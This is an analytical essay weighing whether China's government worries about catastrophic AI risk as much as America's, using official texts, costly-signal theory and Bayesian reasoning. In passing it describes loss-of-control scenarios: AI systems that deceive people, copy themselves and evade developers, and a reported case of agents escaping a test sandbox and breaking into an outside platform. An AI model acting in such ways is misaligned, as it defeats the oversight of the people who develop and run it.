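# Is the Chinese government as worried about AI catastrophe as the American government?

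## What does the symmetry argument claim?

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and each treats AI as decisive for its wealth and power. Officials in both countries have also warned, mostly since 2023, that advanced AI might help someone kill very many people or might escape human control. How seriously each government takes these risks matters to the other, because a government that thinks its rival is indifferent has a reason to race. Many Americans in politics and technology think China is indifferent. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, summarized their view in 2025 as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" and argued against it in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*

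Defenders of the symmetry argument reply that if we judge both governments by the same standard, the evidence of official concern is no weaker for China than for the United States. The argument takes several forms, and its defenders do not always notice which one they are defending.

### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and *anquan*

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or lasting damage on a national or global scale. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at a minimum of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This is consistent with both the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan and California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Some scientists use the same term to mean human extinction, and a government could take the smaller disaster seriously while thinking extinction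 a fantasy.

Such a disaster could come from misuse, as when a model gives a terrorist the knowledge to make a biological weapon. It could also come from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The usual example is a system that evades its developers, copies itself and gathers resources. The United States and China acknowledged both risks in November 2023, when they and 27 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. The declaration covers "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control".

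Chinese texts are harder to interpret than English ones because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it covers a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a hacked server and a threat to Communist Party rule. In his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked 安全如何保障, literally "*anquan*, how to guarantee it?" *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) reproduces the official English text, which has "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety" instead. An American reader would take the first version to be about spies and hackers, and the second to be about a machine that makes a fatal mistake.

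Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosafety. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded from this placement that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, not politically awkward content. "Controllable" and "loss of control" also need to be read in context. Sheehan warns that Chinese officials have used "controllable" for state control over the technology, for human control over AI and for the control of industrial machinery.

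### The argument in three versions

The weak version is the claim that Chinese concern is no weaker than American concern.

1. Outsiders can judge a government's concern only by public evidence: what its leaders say, what its offices publish, which institutions it sets up and what it does.
2. In China, that evidence includes explicit official concern about catastrophic AI risk, through misuse and through loss of control.
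3. American evidence of the same kinds is not stronger.
4. So Chinese official concern, as far as outsiders can judge, is no weaker than American.

The strong version adds a date and a direction.

1. At the end of 2024 the evidence for the two governments was roughly level.
2. In 2025 the Trump administration made winning the AI race its aim, and so withdrew part of the American evidence.
3. In the same period Chinese leaders and regulators added to theirs.
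4. So Chinese official concern has been greater than American since 2025.

The consistency version is about method, and ranks nobody.

1. A reason for discounting evidence of concern counts against every government to which the reason applies.
2. The usual reasons for discounting Chinese evidence (talk is cheap, growth comes first, companies ignore their pledges) apply in some degree to the United States.
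3. So anyone who uses them against China must discount American evidence by the same measure, or show a difference that matters.

One version can be true while another is false. The weak version would be true if both governments cared next to nothing. The strong version could have been true in December 2025 and false by the following autumn, since it depends on the gap between two levels of worry that can both change. A person who thinks neither government is worried can easily accept the consistency version. Anyone who rejects it must name a difference between the governments at the last step of the argument.

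### Who speaks for each state

All three versions are about governments, but much of the evidence people cite comes from scientists and companies. Only the statements and actions of the offices below count as official.

| Office | What it does on AI | How far its words commit the state |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Xi Jinping and the Party centre | Set priorities through speeches, Politburo study sessions and plenum decisions | Highest authority, little technical detail |
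| State Council (the cabinet) | Issues national policy, including a 2025 white paper on national security that covers AI | Policy for the whole government |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registers public generative AI services and requires security assessments before launch | Binding, and mainly about content and information security |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Most explicit on catastrophe; the Framework is not binding |
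| CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry | Studies and tests models | Technical advice |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles espionage and threats to the state | Authoritative on the "security" half of *anquan* |
| **United States** | | |
| President | Issues executive orders and negotiates with foreign leaders | Directs federal agencies until a successor revokes the order |
| White House science office | Advises the president on technology policy | Speaks for the administration |
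| Commerce Department | Runs chip export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Binding on exports; much of its testing work is voluntary |
| Treasury | Has served as a channel for talks with Beijing | Diplomatic |
| Congress | Holds hearings and writes statutes | Members speak for themselves until a bill becomes law |

Chinese and American offices do not match neatly. Sheehan points out that a Chinese official who quotes Xi gains an advantage in a regulatory fight or a grant application, so Xi's phrases spread down through the system. For example, State Security Minister Chen Yixin discussed AI in an essay on national security in the Party's theory journal in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. American senators are under no similar pressure to use the president's language. A comparison can therefore go wrong by treating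 one worried senator's view as the American government's, or equally by treating a technical committee's guidance as the Chinese leadership's.

### Who defends the argument, and who rejects it

Two comparative studies come closest to testing the weak version, and both use texts from 2024 or earlier. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered public statements from senior figures in each country. They searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and favoured policymakers and congressional testimony for the American sample. They found the same fears in both countries. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, told providers to be careful with models able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Four American senators warned that AI could help people build biological, chemical, cyber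 or nuclear weapons. The most notable difference was that Chinese standards also covered content that "violates core Socialist values".

Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats. Such a search can prove that concern exists in both capitals, but not that it is equal. They describe their method as subjective, and most of the Chinese people they quote on extreme risk are professors.

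Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two countries more methodically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they assembled 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and marked 430 passages by type of risk and type of governance. They graded the overlap between the countries as strong on transparency to users and on reliability, and moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category nearest to catastrophic risk. Within that category, they found fairly close agreement about chemical and biological weapons, although TC260 included that danger in a 2024 standard and removed it from a later draft, and CAICT classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. On AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades human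 oversight, they found some Chinese concern and "undeniably" much more American discussion.

That last finding is the best evidence against the weak version as it stood in spring 2024, but policy documents in both countries have changed since. TC260 first published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which names loss of human control, in September 2024. Nine federal executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was especially prominent among them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The study measured an American position that the next administration partly abandoned, so it cannot support or refute a claim about the years since.

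Some respected analysts hold the weak version, though few state it as a strict comparison. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast, Concordia AI's staff argued that Chinese work on safety was more advanced than outsiders appreciated. Sheehan wrote that year of "mounting evidence" that China shared the worry about extreme risks, but left open which risks the Party had in mind. Thorbecke (2026) goes further in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg column, arguing that the hard part is now persuading Beijing that "safety" is not another name for containment, rather than convincing it that the risks are serious.

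Alex Colville, a researcher who tracks Chinese political language, rejected the argument most sharply. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), he disputed the second premise, arguing that Western readers who see "AI safety" in a Chinese document read their own meaning into it. He cited CAC standards from March 2025, which require developers to test a model against at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly, across 31 risks. The list of risks opens with breaches of "core socialist values". He also questioned three approved chatbots. When he asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two of them named none and praised the government's work instead.

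Colville shows convincingly what Chinese regulators enforce, but not that they are indifferent to catastrophe. A state can censor chatbots and also fear engineered pathogens, and he wrote two months before TC260 added "prevent loss of control" to its principles. He also does not examine the American government, so he gives no evidence against the third premise of the weak version.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) raise a more measured doubt in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They found that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Beijing presents abroad as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, had eminent leaders but no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. They also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled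 them. They conclude that Beijing ranks frontier safety below development, and that recent progress does not prove a high absolute level of concern. This is compatible with the weak version of the symmetry argument, which requires only that Beijing's concern be no weaker than Washington's. But it undermines any inference from the weak version to the claim that Beijing is serious about AI safety.

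The clearest advocate of the strong version is Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he compares Xi's Shanghai speech with Vice President JD Vance's remarks in Europe and finds Xi "positively AI-safety-hawkish by comparison". He adds that the Chinese government is clearly doing more to govern AI, though he concedes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025, about seventeen months before Xi, when the new administration was most eager to sound different from the old one.

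*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) is often the first source people turn to, but it doesn't show that Chinese officials worry more about catastrophe. Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that they "appear more concerned" than American politicians about the social, cultural and political disruption that AI brings, which is a real worry but a different one. He based this on the account of one unnamed Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo, who also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, was not driving Party policy.

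There are two objections to the strong version. The first is that Washington cut less than its rhetoric implied. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that the administration dropped work on bias and privacy and narrowed its standards and testing efforts to cybersecurity and alignment (whether AI does what people intend), where officials still saw catastrophic harm as possible. The second is that the American mood changed in 2026. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, a summary of New York Times reporting from August 2026, says American anxiety rose after AI systems hacked computer networks, while China generally treated the technology as manageable. Specialists also disagreed about Xi's speech. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it his first known mention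 of loss of control specific to AI, but doubted that it proved a fear of misaligned systems. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a meaningful shift in posture and left open whether it was opportunistic.

Labenz is also the main proponent of the consistency version. He complains that American arguments about AI rules end as soon as someone says "but China", and he responds by applying each charge against China to the United States. For example, Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments never published the safety frameworks they promised, but Anthropic, an American developer, removed firm if-then commitments from its own safety policy. The comparison is fair, but it covers only companies, and an argument about governments would need to compare governments.

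The same slippage occurs in online debates over whether a Chinese-built AGI would be worse than an American one. Sceptics ask where China's independent safety nonprofits are, where its companies' detailed scaling policies are, and who has resigned from a Chinese laboratory in protest. These are good questions about the two countries, but the answers would reveal little about whether the Politburo is more or less worried than the White House. The sceptics' better point is that the Chinese government is opaque, which may be the difference that the consistency version requires. Asked what China's top leaders understand about AI, one specialist told China Media Project that outsiders "don't really know". This opacity is a reason to treat any estimate of Chinese concern as tentative, but it doesn't by itself justify a low estimate.

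### What the argument does not claim

No version of the symmetry argument implies that either government is worried enough, since the two could be equally worried and both far less worried than the danger warrants. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, observes that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

Shared worry does not imply cooperation, either. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and expects each state to reduce risk for its own security, whatever the other does. He still recommends talks, because each side can learn from them whether the other's officials have thought hard about a risk, which is useful to know about a rival it does not trust. Xi's own text shows the obstacle on the Chinese side. In the same paragraph in which he asked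 that AI stay "always under human control", he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which Sheehan reads as a dig at the United States.

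## What would show that a government is worried?

Xi Jinping asked in Shanghai that AI stay "always under human control". A leader who feared losing control of AI would say this, but a leader without that fear might say it too, since the phrase pleases foreign guests and commits China to nothing in particular. Most official remarks about AI, Chinese or American, are weak evidence for the same reason. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a remark is if the government is worried than if it is not. A remark with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it gives outsiders no evidence about whether the government is worried, however alarming it sounds.

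"Worried" also needs a fixed meaning, or each side will pick the one that suits it. A sensible threshold is that senior officials think catastrophic AI risk is real enough to affect what the government does.

### Five tests

Analysts have to judge how much more likely a worried government would be to give a particular speech than an unworried one, because there is no large sample of both kinds of government from which to calculate it. It helps to ask how high the speaker or document ranks, how specifically the text refers to catastrophe, whether it binds anyone, what the government gives up by issuing it, and whether it is aimed at citizens or foreigners.

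Rank matters because a junior official can say things that the leadership neither believes nor notices. In China the most authoritative statements are texts that the leaders negotiate and approve together, such as Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of Central Committee meetings (plenums), according to Wang's 2025 guide for the RAND Corporation, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng called the July 2024 plenum one of the strongest public signs that China's top leaders cared about AI safety. The Politburo also holds study sessions at which an outside expert briefs the leaders, and CSIS, a Washington research institute, treats these as important signals of the leaders' priorities.

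Chinese newspapers also differ in authority. An editorial in the *People's Daily* reflects views that the Central Committee has approved. Wang read a 2015 *Beijing Daily* article on the "Chinese Dream", which the head of the Party's history office wrote under his own name, as the view of one influential man. An essay on rogue AI in a Chinese newspaper needs the same check of who wrote it and who published it.

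Specific warnings are better evidence of worry than vague ones, because vague words fit any motive, as the several Chinese uses of "controllable" show. When a text names engineered pathogens or a system that copies itself, there are fewer other explanations. A text that also proposes a countermeasure is stronger evidence, since somebody had to think about how the disaster would happen. American officials' praise for responsible innovation is as vague as Chinese officials' praise for controllable AI.

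A text is binding if someone can get into trouble for ignoring it. Its verbs are a clue. Horsley notes in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* that a 2018 State Council circular told agencies what they "must" do, whereas Chinese policy documents more typically use "should". But the test applies to the passage about catastrophe, and a binding document may not contain one. The CAC's rules on generative AI are mainly about content and information security. Ng pointed out that regulators could add biological weapons to the assessments these rules require if they became concerned, so the rules are worth watching, but this possibility does not show that anyone is concerned yet.

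A rule can bind companies without requiring the state to give anything up, so whether the state gives something up is a separate question. It may give up money, growth, military advantage or the freedom to change course.

The audience matters because a government addressing foreigners has a reason to sound responsible whether or not it is worried. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) considered whom TC260 was addressing in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee published an official English translation and linked the first version to Chinese diplomacy, which suggests a foreign audience. But it released the second version during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was a week away. The first version had also already led to new domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded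 that the audience was mainly domestic. The same question applies to Vance's Paris speech, which was aimed at least partly at Europeans.

Party leaders may not be candid even in texts written for a domestic audience. According to Wang, they argue in restricted channels called *neibu* ("internal") and publish the result once they have agreed. Public texts are therefore better evidence of what officials must now do than of what the leaders said before they agreed.

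### Which documents to compare

A fair comparison needs texts of similar rank. The closest matches are these:

| Chinese text | Nearest American match | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi | Speech by the president | Chinese officials must repeat Xi's phrases |
| Plenum decision | A president's published strategy, loosely | Party leaders negotiate a plenum decision; a president can issue a strategy alone |
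| State Council opinion | Executive order | An order can have the force of law, but the next president can revoke it |
| CAC rules on AI services | Federal agency regulation | Chinese courts cannot directly review the rules |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute (NIST) | Chinese guidance tends to become binding sooner |
| Law passed by the National People's Congress | Act of Congress | The Party leads Chinese legislation |
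| None | Senator's hearing, letter or bill | No Chinese legislator speaks independently |

The two frameworks are the easiest pair to justify comparing. Both are voluntary guidance, and Sheehan and Singer compare them directly, although they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

A State Council opinion and an American executive order both let the top of the executive direct the bureaucracy without a new statute, but they differ in legal status. According to the Library of Congress (2014), Chinese documents with titles such as "opinions" or "notices" are normally "regulatory documents", which rank below the formal regulations that the premier issues by signed order. Horsley adds that such documents are generally binding even though they fall outside China's Legislation Law. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research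 Service, that an executive order can have the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on powers delegated by Congress.

The bigger difference is how long the evidence stays current. A new president can "immediately revoke, modify, or supersede" a predecessor's orders, according to a Congressional Research Service passage reproduced in FAS's *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Congress can make an order last by writing it into statute, but until it does, the order is evidence about the president who signed it and very little evidence about the next one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, call the general problem a "type shift". Theories of signalling usually assume that a state's underlying aims stay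 fixed, but leaders change, and so do the aims of the same leaders. In the United States, the dates when a new president could take office are known in advance. Chinese evidence also goes out of date, but it is harder to tell when because Xi has been in charge since 2012.

China has no independent equivalent of Congress. Article 3 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily translation, 2023) places legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party. An American senator, by contrast, can hold a hearing to embarrass the president. An act of Congress signed by the president is strong evidence of worry because politicians who don't answer to each other have agreed on it. A Chinese law cannot show that kind of agreement, though it may be a clearer guide to what the leadership wants.

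### Costly signals

The test of cost comes from a theory about threats. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to argue that states can make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. With ordinary threats, a bluffing leader and a serious one will use the same words. A signal separates them only if the bluffer would have to give up too much to send it.

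In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can signal their interests credibly. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they take on a burden that they bear whatever happens next, such as mobilizing troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though doing so creates a greater risk of war. He acknowledged as a puzzle that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in some real cases.

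Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals, sunk costs and tied hands, differ in when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives two more types. Installment costs fall in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs fall now, but the sender can win them back by keeping the promise. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs improved credibility at every level. The other three types did so only when the costs were high, and otherwise did no better than costless statements. The experiments measured how people perceive signals, not how reliable the signals are. Still, they are a reason not to give much credit for a token budget or a pledge that nobody will remember.

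*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four kinds of costly signal to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. Public commitments to test models tie a government's hands, and a pledge made abroad has some value because foreign audiences can also hold a government to its word. Licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Continuing to verify AI systems or to account for chips in data centres is an installment cost, and investing in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost.

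Fearon's theory has to be applied carefully to worry, because it describes leaders who want to convince an opponent that they will fight. A government that fears AI may not want to convince anyone. CSET points out that not all signals are intentional, and evidence that nobody meant as a signal may be better for that reason. For example, a procurement notice for equipment to test whether models can help with pathogens would reveal more than a line about pathogens in a summit speech, because the notice is written for suppliers.

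Expense alone does not prove worry, either. CSET's examples of costly signals include registration requirements for algorithms, which China has. These take officials and companies time and money, but a government that cared only about political content would impose them too. American controls on chip exports cost American companies sales, but the government might accept that loss just to win the AI race. Neither policy is therefore much evidence of worry about catastrophe. To show worry, a government would have to make a sacrifice that an unworried government would refuse, such as holding back a profitable and politically harmless model until it passes a test for help with biological weapons.

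### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. In its odds form:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the government is worried ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

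Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a government is worried. Its leader then gives a speech about losing control of AI, which the outsider thinks 60 per cent of worried governments would produce and 50 per cent of unworried ones. The speech multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, which raises the probability of worry from 50 to about 55 per cent. Later the government issues a binding, expensive rule that the outsider thinks 30 per cent of worried governments would issue and 10 per cent of unworried ones. The rule multiplies the odds by 3, bringing them to 3.6 to 1, or a probability of about 78 per cent.

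The rule alone would have produced a probability of 75 per cent, so the speech added only three points. The starting point matters more than the speech. A sceptic who began at odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent, would finish at 1.2 to 1, or about 55 per cent, after seeing the same speech and rule. The two people would end up 23 points apart while agreeing about every piece of evidence. In much of the argument about Chinese intentions, people may think they disagree about a document when they actually disagree about what they believed before reading it.

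### Repeated slogans and silence

Ratios can be multiplied only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. Suppose Xi uses a new phrase about AI, with a ratio of 1.2, and nine ministers then repeat it in speeches. Wang describes how Party officials show loyalty by repeating the leadership's set phrases, called *tifa*, word for word, a practice called *biaotai*. Ministers would therefore repeat Xi's phrase whether or not they were worried, so their speeches have ratios close to 1. Starting from even odds, Xi's speech raises the probability to about 55 per cent, and the ministers' speeches leave it near there. Treating all ten speeches as independent would wrongly raise it to 86 per cent, because ten ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 6.2.

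Counting how often a word appears in a single document is also weak evidence. Many analysts noted that *anquan* ("security") appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, and some concluded that security had overtaken other priorities. Wang rejects this method and looks instead at how a phrase arose, how widely leaders accepted it and where it stands in major Party documents. A minister supplies new evidence by adding something a slogan did not require, such as a deadline, a budget or a named danger. A collective document that adopts a leader's phrase is also new evidence, because the other leaders could have kept it out. Deng Xiaoping's line that "peace and development" were the theme of the times dates from 1978, but leaders went on disputing it, and it did not reach a Party Congress report until 1987.

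American officials also repeat their president, though less uniformly. Five agency press releases that quote the same executive order count as one piece of evidence, as do ten newspaper reports of the same speech.

The same formula also shows when silence is evidence. If 90 per cent of worried governments would mention catastrophe in a certain document, and 30 per cent of unworried ones would, then silence has a ratio of 10 ÷ 70, or about 0.14, which lowers even odds to a probability of about 12 per cent. If the figures were 20 and 10 per cent, silence would have a ratio of 80 ÷ 90, and the probability would barely move, to 47 per cent. These figures are also illustrative, but they support the rule that an omission counts as evidence when a worried author would almost certainly have included the subject. Leaving loss of control out of a national catalogue of AI risks would therefore count,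 but leaving it out of a trade minister's speech wouldn't.

A government may still be worried about a danger after dropping it from a later document. In February 2024, TC260 warned about deceptive and self-replicating models, but it left the warning out of a draft standard that May. An analyst writing in June could reasonably have concluded that the committee had lost interest. Yet the Framework that it published by September discusses frontier risks at length, as Ng notes. The draft was a standard for companies to assess themselves against, so the committee may have left out dangers for which no agreed test existed.

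In a closed system, public silence is also weaker evidence that a government is unworried. Chinese officials may have argued about AI disasters for years in *neibu* (internal) papers that no foreigner has seen. American officials leak, testify and write memoirs, so if they were worried, a complete absence of public discussion would be more surprising. The likelihood ratio for Chinese silence should therefore be closer to 1 than the ratio for American silence.

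### The consistency rule

The ratio depends only on how probable the evidence is from a worried government and from an unworried one. So if a Chinese pledge and an American pledge match on all five tests, they should have the same ratio, unless some difference between the two systems changes one of those probabilities. Under this consistency rule, an analyst who gives matching pledges different ratios has to name the difference and explain which probability it changes.

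A good reason to discount a Chinese statement of worry has to explain why an unworried government would be likely to make it too. "You can't trust Beijing" doesn't do this. "An unworried Chinese minister would repeat this phrase anyway, because his career depends on it" does, and so it makes the statement weaker evidence of worry. American statements might be stronger evidence for a reason Fearon (1994) gives in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. Leaders with stronger domestic audiences, as in democracies, lose more by backing down, so they should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian leaders. This may not apply to AI safety. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to gain by it.

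If the Chinese state turns voluntary guidance into binding rules faster than the American government does, TC260's framework deserves a somewhat higher ratio than NIST's. How much higher is uncertain. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer could cite in October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which has little to do with mass death or loss of control.

The rule is needed because people's existing views can affect which signals they believe. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how the legislators judged a state's resolve, but how credible they found the signals varied a great deal with their existing attitudes to foreign policy. If experienced politicians do this, analysts who already have a view of China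 or of Trump probably do too. The rule also constrains people who think well of Beijing. Anyone who dismisses a voluntary American agreement as theatre must dismiss a voluntary Chinese one too.

The rule doesn't require equal starting odds. Someone may think a one-party state with a long record of secrecy is less likely to be worried about AI, or more likely, and set their starting odds to match. But they can't use the same reason twice. A reader who starts with low odds for China because its government is secretive, and then discounts every Chinese statement for the same secrecy, has counted one doubt many times. This is the same mistake as counting ten speeches that repeat one slogan as ten pieces of evidence, except that it lowers the estimate of China's worry instead of raising it.

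## What have China's leaders and official documents said?

China's top leaders have warned about AI in general terms. TC260, the standards committee that works under the guidance of the CAC, has described in more detail how AI might escape human control. The leaders can commit the state but have said little about how a disaster would happen, while TC260 has said much more and cannot commit anyone. These are the main texts since 2024, graded by rank and by how specifically they refer to catastrophe:

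| Date | Text | Rank | How specific about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, first edition | Technical committee | High: AI gains resources, copies itself, seeks power |
| Jan 2025 | Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos | One of the top seven leaders | Low: reckless competition, poor brakes |
| Apr 2025 | Politburo study session | Highest | Low: new risks, early warning |
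| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Government, for foreign partners | Low: misuse, emergency response |
| Aug 2025 | "AI Plus" plan | State Council | None |
| Sept 2025 | Framework, second edition | Technical committee | High: adds a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Nov 2025 | CAICT's AI safety report | Ministry research academy | Medium: names loss of control, gives it low urgency |
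| Nov 2025 | Arms control white paper | State Council's information office | Medium: AI and dual-use chemicals |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech | Highest | Medium: names loss of control, gives no scenario |
| Sept 2026 | Chen Yixin's article | Minister | Medium on cyberattack, nothing reported on loss of control |
| Sept 2026 | Framework, third edition | Technical committee | High: self-accelerating AI, reported incidents, human survival |

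### The leaders

Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke to foreign politicians and executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to AI Safety in China, he called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". He compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must be able to trust before speeding up. Ding heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, so few people in China outrank him on this subject. But the speech is only weak evidence that the government is worried, because he named no disaster and a country that is behind in AI has a reason to call racing reckless whether or not it is worried.

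At a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, Xi told members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges, according to the official readout. He asked for laws, ethical rules and a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". The session is better evidence than Ding's speech, because Xi was addressing the leadership itself, so a wish to impress foreigners can't explain what he said. But an early-warning system could be meant for chatbots that spread rumours or for AI that escapes human control, and much of the readout was about making China self-reliant in chips and software.

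Xi was more specific fifteen months later at the World AI Conference, which he was attending for the first time since China began hosting it in 2018 (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows*). The Chinese text of his speech (Xi, 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*) has four proposals, and safety is the second, after openness and innovation. Under safety, he asked governments to prevent malicious use and to keep AI "always" under human control. Near the end he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their "measures to prevent loss of control" (防范失控的措施).

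The word 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") is stronger evidence of worry than "controllable". In this speech it follows a demand that humans stay in control of AI, so Xi most likely meant machines that people cannot stop. But he didn't say how this might happen or how many people it might hurt, and nothing he announced was aimed at preventing it. He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, new centres for AI applications and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also compared AI to a legendary fast horse that China wants to run both quickly and steadily. The speech is some evidence that Xi is worried, but he gave up very little by making it.

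On 15 September 2026, journalists asked the Foreign Ministry about American researchers who feared that AI might kill everyone. The spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His reply is nearly identical to Xi's July sentence, so it adds almost nothing new.

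According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, gave a new kind of warning on 1 September. It was about frontier models that break out of sandboxes (closed test environments), bypass safety limits and attack real systems outside. In July, agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The warning shows that someone at the regulator had followed the incident and thought it mattered to China.

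State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote on 13 September 2026 that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek, lists the six main risks in his article. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use AI models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages. The others were attacks on infrastructure, theft of sensitive data by foreign spies, limits on technology exports, threats to public order and the use of AI in war. An attack on a power grid could be a catastrophe, so Chen's article is some evidence of concern about misuse. But the dangers he describes come from rivals, which gives China a reason to build stronger models as well as a reason for caution. The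 reported list does not include AI escaping its makers' control, though Chen had an obvious opportunity to include it.

In an earlier essay, from April 2025, Chen repeated the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable". The slogan is too common to support AI Safety in China's suggestion that he was hinting at loss of control. In the same passage, he wrote about AI and other new technologies reshaping global power and the way societies are governed, which fits the priorities he set out in 2026.

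Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, is one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI policy, but it is not neutral. It promotes international dialogue on AI safety and, according to its *Special Edition*, hosted its own forum at the 2025 World AI Conference, so it has a reason to look for Chinese concern and to present it generously. Its readings of official documents are better supported than its reading of Chen's slogan. The Chinese texts of Xi's speech and of the third edition of the Framework explicitly mention loss of control, and Reuters reads the first two editions the same way. According to Concordia AI, its own survey, the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, came out on 14 July 2026, three days before Xi spoke and two months before the third edition of the Framework.

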